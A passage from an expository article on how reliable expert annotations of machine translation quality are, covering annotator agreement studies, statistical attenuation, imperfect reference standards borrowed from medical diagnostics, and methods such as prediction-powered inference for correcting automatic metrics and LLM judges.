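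Under Klaus Krippendorff's convention, data with an alpha of at least 0.8 are reliable, and data between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Expert annotation of translations rarely reaches these levels. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared three rounds of MQM from WMT's 2023 contest and found agreement well below 0.667 in both language pairs. They also commissioned two rounds of MQM for 70 language pairs, and alpha was negative or close to zero for English–Hindi and English–Thai.

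Alpha for WMT's 2025 ESA scores was also below 0.667 for nearly all of the 14 language pairs. English to Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with an alpha above 0.90 in every kind of text. Almaghout and colleagues read samples of these translations and found that about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The annotators had given these zero, as instructed. Alpha was high because they agreed almost perfectly about which translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic, and it hardly reflects how well they agreed about the rest.

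Almaghout and colleagues suspect that the 0.667 threshold is unrealistic for this task. The worked example suggests they are right, at least for ranking systems, where noise on single segments averages out. There is less reason to relax the threshold for testing a metric on single segments, because the noise remains in the scores that the metric has to match.

The marked errors overlapped only partly between rounds of MQM. Even when a single shared character counted as a match, the F1 between rounds was 0.51. By severity, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. By type, it was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.19 for awkward style. Annotators almost never agreed that a segment was free of errors (F1 0.10), perhaps because many segments had several sentences and someone nearly always found something small to mark.

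*LQM* (2026), which proposes a more linguistic version of MQM, reports a much higher character F1 of 0.760 between annotators. But F1 dropped to 0.440 when spans had to match exactly, and to 0.388 when annotators also had to agree on the type and severity of the error. Character F1 also tends to be higher for bad translations, because annotators mark more of the text and overlap more by chance. Two annotators who each mark a random half of the text will get an F1 of about 0.5, while two who each mark a random tenth will get about 0.1. The figure from one collection of texts is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another.

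Professional annotators agree with themselves more than with each other, but not perfectly. In the English–Japanese trials of contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues included duplicate translations. When the same annotator scored a translation twice under the same conditions, the two scores differed by 5 to 14 points out of 100 on average, depending on the group of annotators and the number of translations on the screen. Scores from two different annotators differed by 13 to 20 points. So a good part of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

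### Missed errors or disputed errors?

An F1 of 0.51 could mean that experts reject about half of the errors that other experts mark, or that each expert overlooks many errors they would accept if someone pointed them out. The second is much less damaging to the expert standard, because more work would fix it. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that helps distinguish between the two.

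The study used news translations from WMT's 2023 contest, covering 247 Chinese–English segments from 16 systems and 100 English–German segments from 13 systems. Each set of systems included one human translation. Three professionals annotated each document independently using MQM. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their own annotations, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised annotations by automatic systems. The annotators could delete, change or add errors, and nobody told them where the existing marks came from.

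The table gives the results as percentages of the errors already marked:

| Language pair | Source of the existing marks | Deleted | Changed | Left alone | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | The annotator | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| Chinese–English | A colleague | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| Chinese–English | A program | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 |
| English–German | The annotator | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
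| English–German | A colleague | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| English–German | A program | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 |

Annotators added many errors even to their own work. After the second look, roughly a quarter of the Chinese–English errors and nearly a third of the English–German errors were new. The annotators were professionals who do MQM regularly, and the texts were ordinary news. They added far more errors to the programs' marks because they had already found 2.7 times as many errors as the programs in the first place.

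When two annotators worked separately, the text they marked overlapped little, with a character F1 of about 0.3. But annotators who saw a colleague's marks deleted only a fifth to a quarter of them, so most of the disagreement seems to come from experts overlooking errors.

An annotator might also leave a colleague's mark alone out of politeness or haste. To check this, Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document per language pair. In each translated segment, they labelled one or two words that none of the three annotators had marked as a major error of a random type. They added these false errors to the marks of whichever annotator had found the most errors. The annotators left 12.8% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, and changed another 4 to 5% without deleting them.

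Riley and colleagues had expected annotators to remove nearly all of the false errors. Annotators removed fewer, largely because a few people left many unchanged. The median annotator left 8.8% unchanged in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German annotator left 78.8%. An organizer could plant false errors to find such annotators before relying on their work.

Annotators left 61.9% of their colleagues' marks unchanged in Chinese–English, but only 12.8% of the randomly planted false errors. In English–German the figures were 67.3% and 24.8%. Deference can't explain gaps of this size. But a random major error is easier to reject than a colleague's debatable point about style, so deference may explain more of the agreement with colleagues than the false errors suggest.

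### Does higher agreement mean higher quality?

Riley and colleagues go further and conclude that re-annotation improves the annotations. They have no true list of errors to compare with, so they rely on agreement between people who have not seen each other's work. If expert 1 revises their own marks and expert 3 revises expert 2's, no one has worked on both results, so any increase in agreement must come from something the experts perceive independently.

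Agreement did increase. Pairwise agreement in the table works like pairwise accuracy, except that a tie also counts as a verdict.

| Marks on one side | Marks on the other side | Character F1, Chinese–English | Character F1, English–German | Pairwise agreement, Chinese–English | Pairwise agreement, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Expert 2 | 0.306 | 0.324 | 0.526 | 0.572 |
| Expert 1, revised by expert 1 | Expert 2 | 0.321 | 0.346 | 0.534 | 0.590 |
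| Expert 1 | Expert 2, revised by expert 3 | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.551 | 0.612 |
| Expert 1, revised by expert 1 | Expert 2, revised by expert 3 | 0.372 | 0.384 | 0.573 | 0.646 |

The gain is consistent but modest, and the starting point is low. Two raters who chose between translations by coin toss, without ties, would reach a pairwise agreement of 0.5.

Character F1 would also have risen somewhat because the annotators marked more text the second time, which increases the overlap expected by chance, and character F1 does not correct for chance. In Chinese–English, the number of marked errors grew by about 19% when annotators revised their own work and 34% when they revised a colleague's. Pairwise agreement is less affected by this problem and also rose, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

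A more serious problem, as with the 2021 data, is that independent experts can share a bias, and a second look could make it worse. If translators as a group mark harmless oddities of style that no reader would notice, they would find more of these the second time. Their lists of errors would become more alike, but the scores would be a worse measure of what readers care about.

Riley and colleagues also did not compare re-annotation with simply combining two separate annotations. A list that two people have worked on should be more complete than one person's list, just as the average of two ratings is steadier than a single rating. Without that comparison, an organizer can't tell from the results whether the second annotator should see the first one's marks.

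Still, the conclusion is plausible. Annotators deleted most of the nonsense and kept most of their colleagues' marks, as one would expect if a first pass mainly misses errors. Re-annotation very likely makes an expert standard more complete. It also makes the standard more valid if the extra errors matter, but agreement between translators can't show whether they do.

### Showing translations side by side

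If annotators mostly miss errors, it should help to show them several translations at once, since after noticing an error in one they know to look for it in the next. Song and colleagues did find that annotators marked shared errors far more consistently when two translations were on the screen together. The improvement partly carried over to translations that had not been shown together, where the share of common errors marked consistently rose from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German.

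More pairs of translations also tied with side-by-side MQM, 17% in Chinese–English and 12% in English–German, compared with about 7% in each with ordinary MQM. Many of the differences between similar translations in ordinary MQM may therefore come from chance differences in what annotators noticed. In English–German, the human translation was statistically significantly ahead of GPT-4's with ordinary MQM (p = 0.037), but the lead almost disappeared with side-by-side MQM (p = 0.412).

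Two features of the study weaken the comparison. The annotators made the ordinary MQM annotations in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, when they had another year of experience. Song and colleagues also excluded one Chinese–English annotator who had marked far more errors than the others, along with every segment that person had worked on, which left 220 of 377 segments. Including the annotator makes little difference to the consistency figures. But experts miss so many errors that the annotator who marked the most might have been the best of the group, and removing an outlier makes the remaining annotators look more alike even if the outlier was right.

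Contrastive ESA, which WMT chose for its 2026 contest, extends the idea to more than two translations. In the main trial by Zouhar and colleagues, the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points when they saw three translations at once instead of one. But annotators did not become more consistent with themselves (9.7 points with one translation, 10.5 with three). They also marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 instead of 1.9, so the time saved may have come partly from less thorough marking.

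A translation's score also depends slightly on the other translations shown with it. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that it loses about half a point when a stronger translation is on the screen. They call the effect negligible, and it is for most comparisons, especially since they choose the accompanying translations at random. But it is close to the 0.6-point gap between the top two systems in the three-translation version.

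### Planning who judges what

An organizer can also reduce noise by controlling which annotator gets which translation, without changing the task. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 MQM segment ratings of translations from WMT's 2022 contest, with three professionals rating each document. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing ratings from this collection under different rules.

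Their measure of success, stable ranking probability, is strict. If one simulated study finds that system A is significantly better than B and that C is significantly better than D, a repetition counts as agreeing only if it ranks both pairs in the same order. The differences need not be significant again.

The most effective rule was to give all systems' translations of a document to the same annotator. In English–German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations without restriction, because the annotator's strictness and tastes about that text affect all systems equally. Adjusting each annotator's scores to a common average and spread also helped, but mainly in studies that had assigned translations badly.

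Given a fixed budget, collecting one rating each on many documents was better than collecting two each on half as many. This approach suits contests that only rank systems, but a data set with one rating per translation is a weak standard for judging metrics on single segments. *In the Blind* finds that only 19.2% of segment-system combinations in WMT's 2026 data have more than one annotation, so for the rest, metrics are judged against one person's annotation from a single occasion.

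Dividing the workload equally among annotators gave more stable rankings in English–German, but dividing it very unequally did so in English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this difference to an oddity in their data. Pairs of English–Chinese annotators agreed well about the overall ranking (Kendall's tau 0.85) but poorly about single documents (0.29), so it was safer to let each person judge a lot of text. The English–German annotators agreed less about the overall ranking (0.69) but more about single documents (0.40). Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, combined with training to reduce the differences between annotators.

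They also warn that a more stable ranking may be further from the true one. Ranking systems alphabetically, for example, would be perfectly stable. Every simulated study drew on the same six or seven people per language pair, so the simulations can't show how the results would differ with a new team, which may mark far fewer errors, as Kocmi and colleagues found.

### Eleven times as long per segment

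If experts working at normal speed miss many errors, better experts with more time should find them. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, using English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. They recruited 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation, tested and interviewed them, and let them work without time pressure.

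The translators used a new protocol called RATE, which has 11 error categories. They graded severity from 1 to 5 instead of as minor or major, and gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency at the end. They annotated 497 segments in eight versions, one by a human and seven by the systems that had done best in the contest.

Popov and colleagues also had a larger in-house group annotate the same segments with ESA. These were native Russian speakers with certified advanced English, but they did not need a degree or experience in translation. The comparison with WMT's own ESA data came out as follows, where a "group" of systems means systems that a significance test cannot tell apart:

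| | WMT's ESA | In-house ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment and system | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Groups of systems, by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups of systems, by MQM-style score | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The MQM-style score uses the usual weights for major and minor errors. By this measure, RATE separated all eight versions from each other.

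Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the protocol. The in-house group's results support this, since the group used ESA and still found five times as many errors as WMT's annotators. But Popov and colleagues overstate the similarity between the two protocols by calling them identical. The in-house annotators saw all eight versions together, like the RATE annotators, and their guidelines had extra examples of major and minor errors in Russian. Because the people, time, instructions and layout all differed, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

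The headline figures overstate the difference between the two groups that Popov and colleagues hired. The RATE translators took 2.6 times as long as the in-house group and earned twice as much per hour, so each segment cost about five times as much. They found 56% more minor errors but only 4% more major ones. This comparison is rough because RATE's severity ratings had to be converted, with 4 and 5 counted as major and 2 and 3 as minor.

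Popov and colleagues argue that the RATE translators found what others had found and more, because RATE covered 90% of the errors in WMT's data, while WMT's annotators covered only 21% of RATE's. But they count a segment as 100% covered if the other annotation has no errors in it. WMT's annotators marked only 0.65 errors per segment, so they must have left many segments unmarked. If 60% of segments were empty, RATE could reach 90% by finding three quarters of the errors in the rest. Two automatic systems scored 81% and 85% on the same measure, so a high score does not require much expertise.

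The reliability of the RATE annotations is also unclear. Three in-house annotators worked on every segment, and on average one annotator's marks covered 59% of the errors another had marked. Only one RATE translator worked on each segment, so we don't know whether a second translator with the same qualifications and six minutes for the task would have marked the same errors.

Annotators with a strong shared preference would separate eight systems very well but could still rank them incorrectly. The number of groups also depends on the formula. When Popov and colleagues added up RATE's five severity levels instead of converting them, the top three versions, one of them human, fell into a single group.

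The first-named authors work for Yandex, and a Yandex system was among the eight. The annotators do not seem to have favoured it, since it came fifth on both RATE's MQM-style score and the average of accuracy and fluency. However, it ranked third on fluency and sixth on accuracy, and Popov and colleagues argue that current methods neglect fluency. It came fourth on the score they prefer. Their argument may still be right, but it would be more convincing from researchers without a system in the ranking.

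### When to stop

Popov and colleagues acknowledge that annotation quality "cannot be objectively measured", so they rely on indirect signs such as the annotators' qualifications, the time they took and the number of errors they found. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues overturned WMT's scores with a more expensive annotation. Someone with a larger budget could now hire two RATE translators per segment, give them half an hour and have them debate their annotations. If a more expensive annotation is always a better standard, then every expert standard is provisional, and so is every judgment of a metric based on it.

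One reason to stop adding annotation work would be that it no longer changes the decision. On the overall scores, WMT's hurried annotators and the RATE translators put 25 of the 28 pairs of versions in the same order, and they agreed on the order of the four lowest-ranked systems. Eleven times the work mostly confirmed WMT's ranking, except at the top, where the RATE translators moved the human translation from third place to first, barely ahead of the best machine. WMT's 34 seconds would have been enough for a buyer choosing between an average system and a poor one, but not for someone who wants to know whether machines have overtaken translators. Even RATE's six minutes might not be enough to settle that.

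When the goal is to find errors, the stopping point comes later. The organizer can estimate how many errors remain with a method from proofreading. If two people working separately each find 100 errors and have 51 in common, then each has found about half of what the other found. If that rate holds for all errors, there are about 100 × 100 / 51, or 196, in total, and the two have missed 47 of them. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same subtle errors, and too high if some of their marks are not errors. It can still help the organizer decide whether to pay for another round.

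Neither approach helps if all the experts share a bias, because a more expensive round would share it too. Evaluators would then need evidence other than another opinion about the translation. Freitag and colleagues mention two older proposals for getting it. One tests whether people who read the translation can answer questions about the text. The other removes words from a human translation and tests whether readers can fill the gaps using the machine translation as a hint. Such tests are crude, and a reader may answer every question correctly but still find the translation unpleasant to read. But if the extra errors that slower experts find don't affect what readers understand or how much they like the text, there is little reason to let those errors decide which metric is best.

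## What statistics says about judging against an imperfect standard

When an expert and a metric disagree about a translation, the expert is sometimes wrong, but a meta-evaluation still counts the disagreement against the metric. Experts' random errors therefore make every metric look worse than it is, while errors that a metric shares with the experts make that metric look better than it is.

### How random errors lower a correlation

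The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect of random errors in 1904. Suppose an expert's score for a segment is the segment's true quality plus a random error that is independent of both the true quality and the metric's score. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. If true quality has a variance of 4 and the random errors a variance of 6, the reliability is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. Two such experts' scores would also have a correlation of 0.4, since true quality is all they have in common.

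A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. The expert's random errors leave the covariance with the metric unchanged, because they are unrelated to the metric. But they raise the standard deviation of the expert's scores from √4 = 2 to √10 = 3.16, which multiplies the correlation by 2/3.16, or 0.63. This is the square root of the reliability. Random errors in the metric's own scores would lower the correlation in the same way, so the general formula is:

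observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the expert scores × reliability of the metric)

Statisticians call this attenuation. Most metrics give the same translation the same score every time, so we can set their reliability to 1. A metric that measured quality perfectly would therefore correlate at only 0.63 with a single expert's scores.

Averaging several experts raises this ceiling because their random errors partly cancel. With three experts, the error variance falls from 6 to 2, so the reliability is 4/6, or 0.67, and the ceiling is 0.82. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* experts as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one expert.

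| Experts per segment | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The ceiling is the same for every metric, so it doesn't favour one over another, but it makes them harder to tell apart. Two metrics with true correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 would have measured correlations of 0.51 and 0.44 against a single expert, and a small sample could easily reverse their order.

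The ceiling, like Krippendorff's alpha, falls when translations differ less in quality. If true quality had a variance of only 1, the reliability would be 1/7 and a perfect metric would reach a correlation of 0.38. A metric's correlation can therefore fall from one year to the next even if neither the metric nor the annotators got worse.

In the same example, a metric with a true correlation of 0.7 correlates better with an expert (0.44) than a second expert does (0.40). This is one reason metrics can appear to beat humans.

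Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling corrects for attenuation if the reliability estimate is accurate and the experts' errors are unrelated to the metric. An observed 0.5 against a single expert would become 0.5/0.63, or 0.79. An observed 0.7 would become 1.11, which is impossible for a correlation. Chance could produce such a figure in a small sample, and so could a metric that makes the same mistakes as the experts. The formula is for Pearson correlation. Random errors lower Kendall's tau too, but by a different amount.

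Random errors matter much less at the system level, where each score averages over many segments. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English for WMT between 2016 and 2019. They resampled the data many times to estimate how often the human ranking of a pair would flip. By their estimate, a metric that always picked the truly better system would still disagree with the human ratings on about 5% of pairs.

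Real metrics did worse, mostly because of their own errors. BERTScore, which uses a neural language model to compare a translation with a reference translation, disagreed with the human ratings on 10.2% of pairs. The metric's bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this, and noise in the human ratings for only 0.3. The noise contributed so little because, on most of the pairs that people could hardly separate, the metric was also close to chance. Noise in expert ratings may therefore explain much of a low correlation on individual segments, but it is a poor explanation for a metric often ranking whole systems wrongly.

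### How missed errors make a good detector look bad

Experts who overlook errors do a different kind of damage to a program that looks for errors. Take 2,000 segments, of which half are faulty. The experts catch 70% of the faulty segments and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. A detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the faulty segments, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of the sound ones alone. If its mistakes are independent of the experts', the segments divide like this:

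| Flagged by | Faulty segments | Sound segments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and detector | 630 | 5 | 635 |
| Experts only | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Detector only | 270 | 95 | 365 |
| Neither | 30 | 855 | 885 |

An evaluator who treats the experts as correct sees only the last column. The experts flagged 750 segments and the detector flagged 635 of those, so its apparent sensitivity is 85%. The experts passed 1,250 segments and the detector passed 885 of those, so its apparent specificity is 71%. The detector flagged the other 365, which count as false alarms even though 270 of them contain real errors that the experts missed.

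Even a perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 76%. Its developer might conclude that it flags too much and adjust it to flag less, which would raise its apparent specificity but make the detector worse.

This analysis comes from medical testing, where researchers often have to judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. The standard method is to treat the older test as perfect, as *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* explains. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* covers 623 patient samples and five tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The usual reference test is a laboratory culture, which almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. Treating culture as perfect made all the newer tests look less sensitive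 and less specific than they were. Two of them turned out to have sensitivities and specificities above 97%.

The closest medical parallel to translation may be a test where an expert has to interpret both the result and the reference it is judged against. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds that when both interpretations are unreliable, researchers underestimate sensitivity and specificity, by amounts that depend on how common the disease is. It recommends having several experts interpret the same material so that researchers can measure and correct for the unreliability.

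### What happens when the mistakes are shared

So far we have assumed that the detector is as likely to find the errors that experts missed as the ones they caught. This is unrealistic, because both experts and detectors find obvious mistranslations easily and struggle with subtle shifts in tone. A detector that learned from expert annotations may also have learned to ignore the errors that experts ignore.

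Consider a detector that still has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% but shares some of the experts' mistakes. It flags 665 of the 700 errors that the experts caught and only 235 of the 300 they missed. It also repeats 30 of their 50 false alarms, and raises 70 of its own. The table compares this detector with some others on the same 2,000 segments:

| Detector | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
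|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 93% | 76% |
| Independent mistakes | 90% | 90% | 85% | 71% |
| Some shared mistakes | 90% | 90% | 93% | 76% |
| As many shared mistakes as possible | 90% | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Exact copy of the experts | 70% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The detector that shares some of the experts' mistakes scores as well as the perfect one. The detector that copies the experts appears flawless, although it misses 30% of the errors. Under this standard, a detector can get a perfect score only by reproducing the experts' mistakes, and finding errors they missed lowers its score.

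*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of the same effect. In a group of 500 patients, 100 would have typhoid, and the reference test would detect 50 of them with no false positives. A new test would detect 80. If the two tests make independent mistakes, the new one detects 40 of the reference's 50 cases, so its apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is its true sensitivity. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among typhoid patients, the new test detects 48 of those 50 cases and 32 of the others. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, though it still misses 20 of the 100 typhoid patients.

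Researchers who know the standard's own error rates can correct for them. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, used simulations to compare two methods for this, one by Staquet and colleagues and one by Brenner. The basic idea is simple. In the translation example, 93.3% of the segments that the experts flagged are faulty, as are 24% of those they passed. The detector with independent mistakes flagged 84.7% of the first group and 29.2% of the second. If *s* is its true sensitivity and *f* its true rate of false alarms, then:

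0.847 = 0.933*s* + 0.067*f*

0.292 = 0.240*s* + 0.760*f*

Solving these equations gives the correct values, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. But the equations assume independent mistakes. For the detector with some shared mistakes, the same method gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 99% each. This makes a good detector look nearly perfect, and the result gives no sign of the error.

Nobody knows the true error rates of translation experts. Latent class models try to do without them by estimating the true status of each case from the pattern of agreement among several tests. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results, which give seven independent proportions to observe. If the tests make independent mistakes, these are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: the share of faulty cases, and a sensitivity and specificity for each test. Allowing for shared mistakes adds unknowns, so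 researchers then need more tests or further assumptions.

In the campylobacter study, the best model allowed for three of the five tests making the same mistakes, because all three detect the bacterium with the same kind of chemistry. A latent class model for translation would need methods that fail for different reasons, which rules out using three metrics trained on the same expert annotations, or three experts who learned the same annotation scheme.

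### Why more experts cannot remove a shared bias

Experts can share mistakes with each other as well as with a metric. If translators as a group dislike a certain harmless phrasing, that dislike affects every score, and averaging the scores won't remove it.

The earlier example can include such a bias. A single expert's scores had a variance of 10, of which 4 came from what the experts had in common. Let only 3 of those 4 be true quality and the remaining 1 be a shared taste that is unrelated to it. Two experts still have a correlation of 0.4, and an organizer who measures reliability will find nothing different. But the results for metrics change:

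| Experts per segment | Reliability | Correlation of a metric that measures only true quality | Correlation of a metric that also reproduces the shared taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Even with unlimited experts, which would make the standard perfectly reliable, a metric that measures only true quality still ranks below one that matches the experts' taste. Hiring more experts makes the organizer more confident in the result but doesn't change which metric ranks higher.

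If every expert deducts two points too many from every translation, no correlation or ranking changes. A bias does harm when it varies from one translation to another, and it distorts a ranking of systems only when it affects some systems more than others. If all the systems use the harmless phrasing equally often, the translators' dislike of it cancels out when one compares the systems' average scores.

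### Why a biased metric can still rank systems

The same reasoning can favour a metric. Wei and Jia describe people as unbiased but noisy judges of a system, and metrics as biased but steady ones. A small, steady bias can do less harm than a lot of noise when the goal is to decide which of two systems is better.

Suppose system A is truly 1 point better than system B, and a human evaluation estimates the difference with a standard error of 2 points. The evaluation will pick the wrong system about 31% of the time. Now suppose a metric is biased against A by 0.4 points, so its estimates centre on 0.6, but it can score thousands of segments for almost nothing and has a standard error of 0.3. It will pick the wrong system only about 2% of the time. If the bias were 1.5 points instead, the metric's estimates would centre on −0.5 and it would be wrong about 95% of the time, and a larger test set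 would make it wrong even more often.

In the WMT data, BERTScore picked the better system as often as a human evaluation with about 600 ratings per system. Wei and Jia calculate that reliably detecting a 1-point difference on WMT's 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings, even from an annotator who always gave a segment its correct score, because segments vary so much in quality. The five best Chinese–English systems of 2019 were within 3 points of each other.

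This may explain why, in WMT's 2020 contest, the first human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better, but a second human evaluation of the pair agreed with them.

These figures come from ratings by crowd workers and researchers. Professional ratings are less noisy, so it would take fewer of them to match BERTScore. The advantage also depends on the metric's bias being small, as it was for the better translation metrics. For summaries of news articles, the metrics Wei and Jia tested picked the wrong system in at least about 30% of pairs, almost entirely because of bias.

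Wei and Jia also have to assume that their raters are unbiased, since they define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many ratings by such people. They point out that Freitag and colleagues make this assumption about professionals instead. The crowd and the professionals ranked the systems quite differently, so the two assumptions cannot both be right. Calling a metric biased therefore means only that its scores differ systematically from the ratings of a chosen group of people.

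### Correcting a metric with expert data

Evaluators can keep a flawed metric and use a small number of expert annotations to correct its results, instead of using the annotations to decide whether to trust it. Any bias in the metric then matters less, because the annotations measure it.

An early version of this idea comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the terms of the earlier example:

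true share of faulty segments = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 26% of the segments, the formula gives 0.16/0.8, so 20% are faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. In one of its examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a model that got everything wrong would score 30%. This judge's raw score is too high for models that are right less than 75% of the time and too low for models that are right more often.

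The correction is fragile when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. The correction formula divides any mismatch by a denominator that is 0.8 for a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, but only 0.2 for one with 60%. If half of the second model's answers are faulty and the judge's specificity on them is 2 percentage points lower than expected, the corrected estimate is 51% with the strong judge and 55% with the weak one, a 5-point error that could easily change which model seems better.

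A newer method, prediction-powered inference, avoids estimating these error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples it also gives more precise estimates than Rogan and Gladen's formula. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted it to comparing two translation systems. Experts annotate both systems' translations of a random sample of segments, and the metric scores those segments and many more. The estimated difference between the systems is:

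average expert difference on the annotated segments + λ × (average metric difference on the other segments − average metric difference on the annotated segments)

The number λ sets the metric's weight and converts the metric's scores into the units of the experts' scores, so they don't need to share a scale.

For example, suppose experts score system A 0.5 points higher than system B on 100 segments. On the metric's own scale, A leads by 2.0 points on these segments but by only 1.5 on 1,000 others. The annotated sample probably favors A by chance, so the experts' figure is probably a little too high. With λ = 0.2, the estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × (1.5 − 2.0), or 0.4 points.

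The estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the metric is. If the metric unfairly gives A an extra 10 points on every segment, both metric averages rise by 10 and their difference stays the same. More generally, both averages come from random samples of the same material, so their expected difference is zero. The correction therefore adds nothing on average, and the estimate's expected value is the average expert difference.

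This argument requires the annotated segments to be a random sample. If the organizer sends only the short documents to the experts, the two metric averages may differ for reasons other than chance. The metric must also not have been trained on the annotated segments, since it would then behave differently on them. Training on expert annotations from earlier years does no harm, because the metric only supplements the expert annotations and nobody takes its agreement with them as proof of quality.

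### How much annotation a metric can save

The metric makes the estimate more precise if its score differences correlate with the experts'. Gao and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of differences when λ is chosen optimally and unannotated segments far outnumber annotated ones. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance falls by 25%, and 750 annotated segments give the same precision as 1,000 without the metric.

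They call the average of this squared correlation over all pairs of systems the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. They calculated it for every available metric on six WMT datasets:

| Dataset | Human scores | Saving with the best metric | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MQM | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MQM | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | MQM | 9.3% | 0.5% |
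| English–Chinese, 2023 | A form of direct assessment | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | A form of direct assessment | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | ESA | 12.4% | 4.3% |

The best metric for English–German was a version of Google's MetricX, trained on MQM data from 2020. Using it, an organizer could annotate about 845 segments instead of 1,000. The saving would be half as large if there were only as many unannotated segments as annotated ones.

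These savings are modest. Zouhar and colleagues cut annotation time by nearly a third by showing annotators three translations at once. Having experts judge both systems on the same segments also helps more than adding a metric. For English–German, Gao and colleagues found that using different segments for each system more than doubled the variance. But a metric costs almost nothing to run, and an organizer can combine it with both methods. The metrics in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one might save more.

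Metrics that rank systems well on their own do not always save the most annotation. In the English–German data, COMET-20 came first on two of the four measures of system-level agreement that Gao and colleagues compared, including one that WMT's own contests use, but only tenth by savings, at 9.1%. A metric can rank systems correctly if its average scores are right, but to save annotation, its scores must follow the experts' from segment to segment. Even a metric that consistently preferred the worse translation would be useful, because λ would be negative and reverse its preferences.

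Noise in the experts' ratings limits the savings, just as it limits correlations. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) proved this for an earlier version of the method that estimates one system's quality. Its formula implies that the saving equals the reliability of the human ratings times the square of the metric's true correlation. With a reliability of 0.4, a perfect metric would therefore save 40%, which is the square of the 0.63 ceiling from the first example. A saving of 15.5% would be more than a third of that maximum.

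Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7% to 13% when evaluating summaries and answers to questions. They estimated that a perfect metric would have saved 58% to 86% with the same raters, while perfectly consistent raters would have saved 30% to 41% with the same metrics. They also found that they could measure the quality of summaries with less noise by having people correct the text and counting the changes. But they warn that changing the raters' task also changes what the ratings measure. An organizer who simplifies the experts' task to make them more consistent should check that the ratings still measure the intended quality.

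### What the method can and cannot guarantee

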